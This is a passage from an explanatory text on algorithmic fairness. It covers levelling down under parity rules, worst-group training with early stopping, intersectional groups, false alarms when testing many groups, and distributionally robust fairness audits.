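The second step misses eight more cancers and finds no additional ones. This happens because a parity rule requires two rates to be equal but does not set how high they should be. Developers then pick the most accurate model that meets the rule, and changing borderline cases in both groups usually reduces accuracy less than raising the lower group's rate to match the higher one.

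Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In both, the gap between groups narrowed partly because the better-off group's results got worse. This alone does not prove levelling down, since some of the loss might have been necessary to help the other group. A developer who reports only the gap hides the loss, because a statement like "the gap fell from 8 points to 0" is true whichever group's results changed.

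They propose minimum rates instead, such as requiring the system to flag at least 85% of cancers in every group. Such a minimum also needs a limit on false alarms, because a system that flags every patient would meet it.

One of several replies in defence of parity is that there is no obvious reason why some people should deserve more prediction errors than others. Kuppler and colleagues make this argument, which Mittelstadt and colleagues quote and criticise. On this view, an unequal model wrongs the group with more errors even if equality would help nobody. The argument is hard to accept for cancer screening, where eight people would have a missed diagnosis for the sake of equality.

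Parity is easier to justify when the good is scarce. One patient's correct diagnosis takes nothing away from another patient, but university places are limited. If a university has 100 places and its admissions rule favours graduates of schools that admitted only men, dropping the rule raises women's chances and lowers men's. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept making the advantaged group worse off in such cases.

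Making everyone worse off temporarily can also force a problem to be fixed. When a lawsuit tried to stop same-sex couples from marrying in Benton County, Oregon, the county suspended all marriage licences until the courts had settled the law. If a face-recognition system fails for one group, a company could likewise withdraw it until it works for everyone. This argument defends withdrawing a system temporarily, but not degrading a model permanently.

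Even critics of parity find a gap in error rates between groups useful as a warning. If one group's error rate is 4% and another's is 12%, the tester has reason to look for missing data or a faulty measurement, whichever model the developer finally releases.

### Training for the worst group

A developer can also train a model to lower its worst-group error. In the method of Diana and colleagues, a program gives each group a weight, trains a model on the weighted data, and multiplies each weight by e^(η × the group's error), where η sets how fast the weights change. If the majority and minority groups have weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and errors of 4% and 12%, and η is 5, the new weights are 0.8 × e^0.2 = 0.98 and 0.2 × e^0.6 = 0.36. The minority's share of the total weight rises from 20% to 27%, so its errors count for more in training the next model. The final system picks one of the trained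 models at random for each prediction. It does not need a person's group as an input, which matters where the law forbids lenders to use that information.

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) found in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that this kind of training fails on large networks unless the developer takes an extra precaution. A large network can fit every training example perfectly, including those in the smallest group. The worst-group loss on the training data is then near zero, so training can barely reduce it further, even though the network does badly on new members of that group.

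The remedy was regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. One form penalises large parameters, and another, early stopping, ends training sooner. The table shows accuracy on test data.

| Task | Smallest training group | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary: worst group | Group robust, usual settings: worst group | Group robust, stopped early: average | Group robust, stopped early: worst group |
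|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water or land bird | 56 waterbirds on land, of 4,795 images | 97.3% | 60.0% | 76.9% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Blond or dark hair | 1,387 blond men, of 162,770 images | 94.8% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| Whether one sentence implies or contradicts another | 1,521 pairs, of 206,175 | 82.5% | 65.7% | 66.4% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

The hair-colour network had evidently learned to treat being male as a sign of dark hair. With early stopping, its accuracy on blond men more than doubled, while its average accuracy fell by 3 percentage points. Early stopping did not help ordinary training, where accuracy on the worst group was 25.0% for hair colour and 6.7% for birds.

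Sagawa and colleagues also corrected for group size. In one bird-classification model, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test data for the smallest group, but by only 1.0 point for the largest. They therefore gave small groups priority by adding C/√n to each group's training loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant the developer tunes.

Group robust training needs a group label for every training example, and much later work tries to remove this requirement. *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior* (2024) reduces the variation in loss between individuals without raising the average loss. It reports success on regression tasks but not on classification tasks.

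*Distributionally Robust Survival Models Under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) covers models that predict how long patients will survive. Methods that emphasise high losses also emphasise recording errors, so the paper's method reduces the influence of likely outliers and concentrates on the worst share of the remaining patients. The method substantially improved worst-group performance on two standard patient datasets. However, it may treat a small group as outliers. If it discards the worst 2% of cases, it can discard an entire group that makes up 1% of the patients and that the model serves very badly.

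Training for robustness to small input changes is no substitute for testing the worst-off group, and it may widen the gaps between groups. Moayeri and colleagues' adversarially trained network lost about twice as much accuracy as an ordinary one when objects appeared on random backgrounds. Waterbirds on land also appear against an unusual background, so adversarial training could be expected to hurt them more than waterbirds on water. Wang, Pan and Wang's results on simple classifiers suggest that some forms of adversarial training can have the opposite effect. Neither study compared groups of people, so a developer who uses adversarial training should measure each group's error rate before and after.

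### Groups that nobody has listed

A list of groups can miss the one that matters. Consider a model with these error rates, where the four groups are equally large:

| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 4% | 16% | 10% |
| 50 and over | 16% | 4% | 10% |
| All ages | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A tester who checks sex and age separately may find no difference, even when errors differ across combinations of the two. In the warfarin data, Li and colleagues found that errors varied much more across combinations of age and race than across either alone. Diana and colleagues' training method allows overlapping groups, so a developer can protect women, older people and older women at the same time.

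When nobody has recorded the groups, the tester can use the worst-subpopulation formula with a minimum share α. Li, Yao and colleagues describe how to estimate the size of a sensitive group without learning who is in it. Each person flips a coin and states their sex truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they flip again and say "female" for heads and "male" for tails. If the share of women is α, the expected share of "female" answers is 1/4 + α/2. When 40% say "female", the estimate is 2 × 0.40 − 0.5 = 30%. No answer reveals anyone's sex for certain.

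However, a high loss among the worst-off share of individuals does not show that the model does badly on a social group. As with the road-sign scenes, the worst 20%, picked one by one, contain every error. For model C their error rate is 29%, compared with 9% for the real minority of that size. The 29% is an upper limit for any group at least that large, but the people in the worst 20% may have nothing in common except that the model did badly on them. Duchi and colleagues compare this to gerrymandering, because the group is drawn around the errors.

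Wrong labels cause the same confusion. If a clerk entered the wrong outcome for 2% of patients, a good model will appear to fail on most of them. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that an attacker could also plant data that look like a neglected minority. They consider their method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because the people it protects may differ from the groups known to suffer discrimination.

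The tester can investigate a suspicious subset in three steps:

1. Describe it by attributes the model's errors did not determine, such as "women over 50 at rural clinics".
2. Have experts check a sample of its labels without seeing the model's answers.
3. Measure the error rate of people who fit the description in fresh data.

If the high error rate disappears in the third step, the subset was probably noise.

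### The worst of twenty groups

Testing even a proper list of groups can produce a false alarm. Suppose a tester checks 20 groups of 50 people each, and the model's true error rate is 10% in every group. Each group should have about five errors, but some will have more and others fewer by chance. The most likely number of errors in the worst group is nine, or 18%, and there is a 39% chance that at least one group reaches 20%. The best group will typically have one or two errors. The observed gap between the best and worst groups averages more than 15 percentage points, even though the true gap is zero.

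Groups get smaller when they are defined by several attributes at once. Two sexes, five age bands and six ethnic groups give 60 combinations, so a test set of 3,000 people has only 50 per combination on average. Diana and colleagues' error bound for the worst group depends mainly on the size of the smallest group, so a large total sample does not help much if one group stays small.

There are several remedies, and a tester can combine them.

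- **Allow for the number of comparisons.** To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, the tester can require each of the 20 groups to pass a test at 5% / 20 = 0.25%. Against an overall rate of 10%, a group of 50 would then need at least 13 errors, or 26%, to count as worse.
- **Measure the worst group again.** The tester picks the worst group using one half of the data and measures its error on the other half. In this example the second measurement would average 10%.
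- **Pull extreme rates towards the average.** Sampling gives each observed rate a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 / 50 = 0.0018. If the true rates vary between groups with a variance of 0.0009, only a third of the observed variation is real. The best estimate for a group at 18% is then 10 + (18 − 10)/3, or about 12.7%.
- **Collect more people from small groups.** With 400 people in each group, the worst observed rate would usually be about 13%.

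The first and third remedies make it easier to miss a real problem. A group of 50 with a true error rate of 20% will usually have about ten errors, too few for the stricter test to flag. The tester should not report such a group as safe. The errors are a reason to collect more data, particularly if an error could do serious harm.

### Whether a fairness finding survives a shift

Fairness results also change from one sample to the next. In *From Fragile to Certified*, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) trained a classifier once on each of eight datasets, then measured the gap between groups on 10,000 random samples of 1,000 people each. The gap varied widely on several datasets, especially on one of home-loan applications. An auditor who drew only one sample could have judged the same model fair or unfair, depending on the sample.

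They therefore audit the largest gap that could arise if the population changed slightly. They consider every distribution within a Wasserstein distance δ of the data, which limits how far people's recorded features can move. They hold group membership and true outcomes fixed.

The calculation is easiest when each person's features can move by at most δ. Suppose a lender approves 60% of group 0 and 55% of group 1, a gap of 5 points. Another 4% of group 0 are rejected but within δ of the model's decision boundary, and 3% of group 1 are approved but within δ of it. In the worst case, the first set gains approval and the second loses it, so the rates become 64% and 52% and the gap grows to 12 points.

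When δ limits the average movement instead, the program ranks people by how much changing the decision about them would widen the gap per unit of movement, and changes the decisions for the highest-ranked people first. Members of a small minority rank high because each decision has a larger effect on their group's approval rate. If 50 of 1,000 applicants belong to the minority, one changed decision moves its approval rate by 2 percentage points, while one in the majority moves that group's rate by about 0.1. A guarantee is therefore hardest to obtain for the smallest groups.

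In a test on the home-loan data, Ehyaei and colleagues trained 10,000 classifiers on samples of 1,000 people and compared each audit's worst case with the gap in the full dataset. The worst case is meant to be an upper limit on that gap, and it was usually larger.

The audit assumes that the recorded groups and outcomes are correct. Because it keeps their proportions fixed, it does not cover a town with more minority applicants or a recession in which more people default. It also measures only the gap between groups, so a model like B, which is wrong about 12% of people in every group, could pass.
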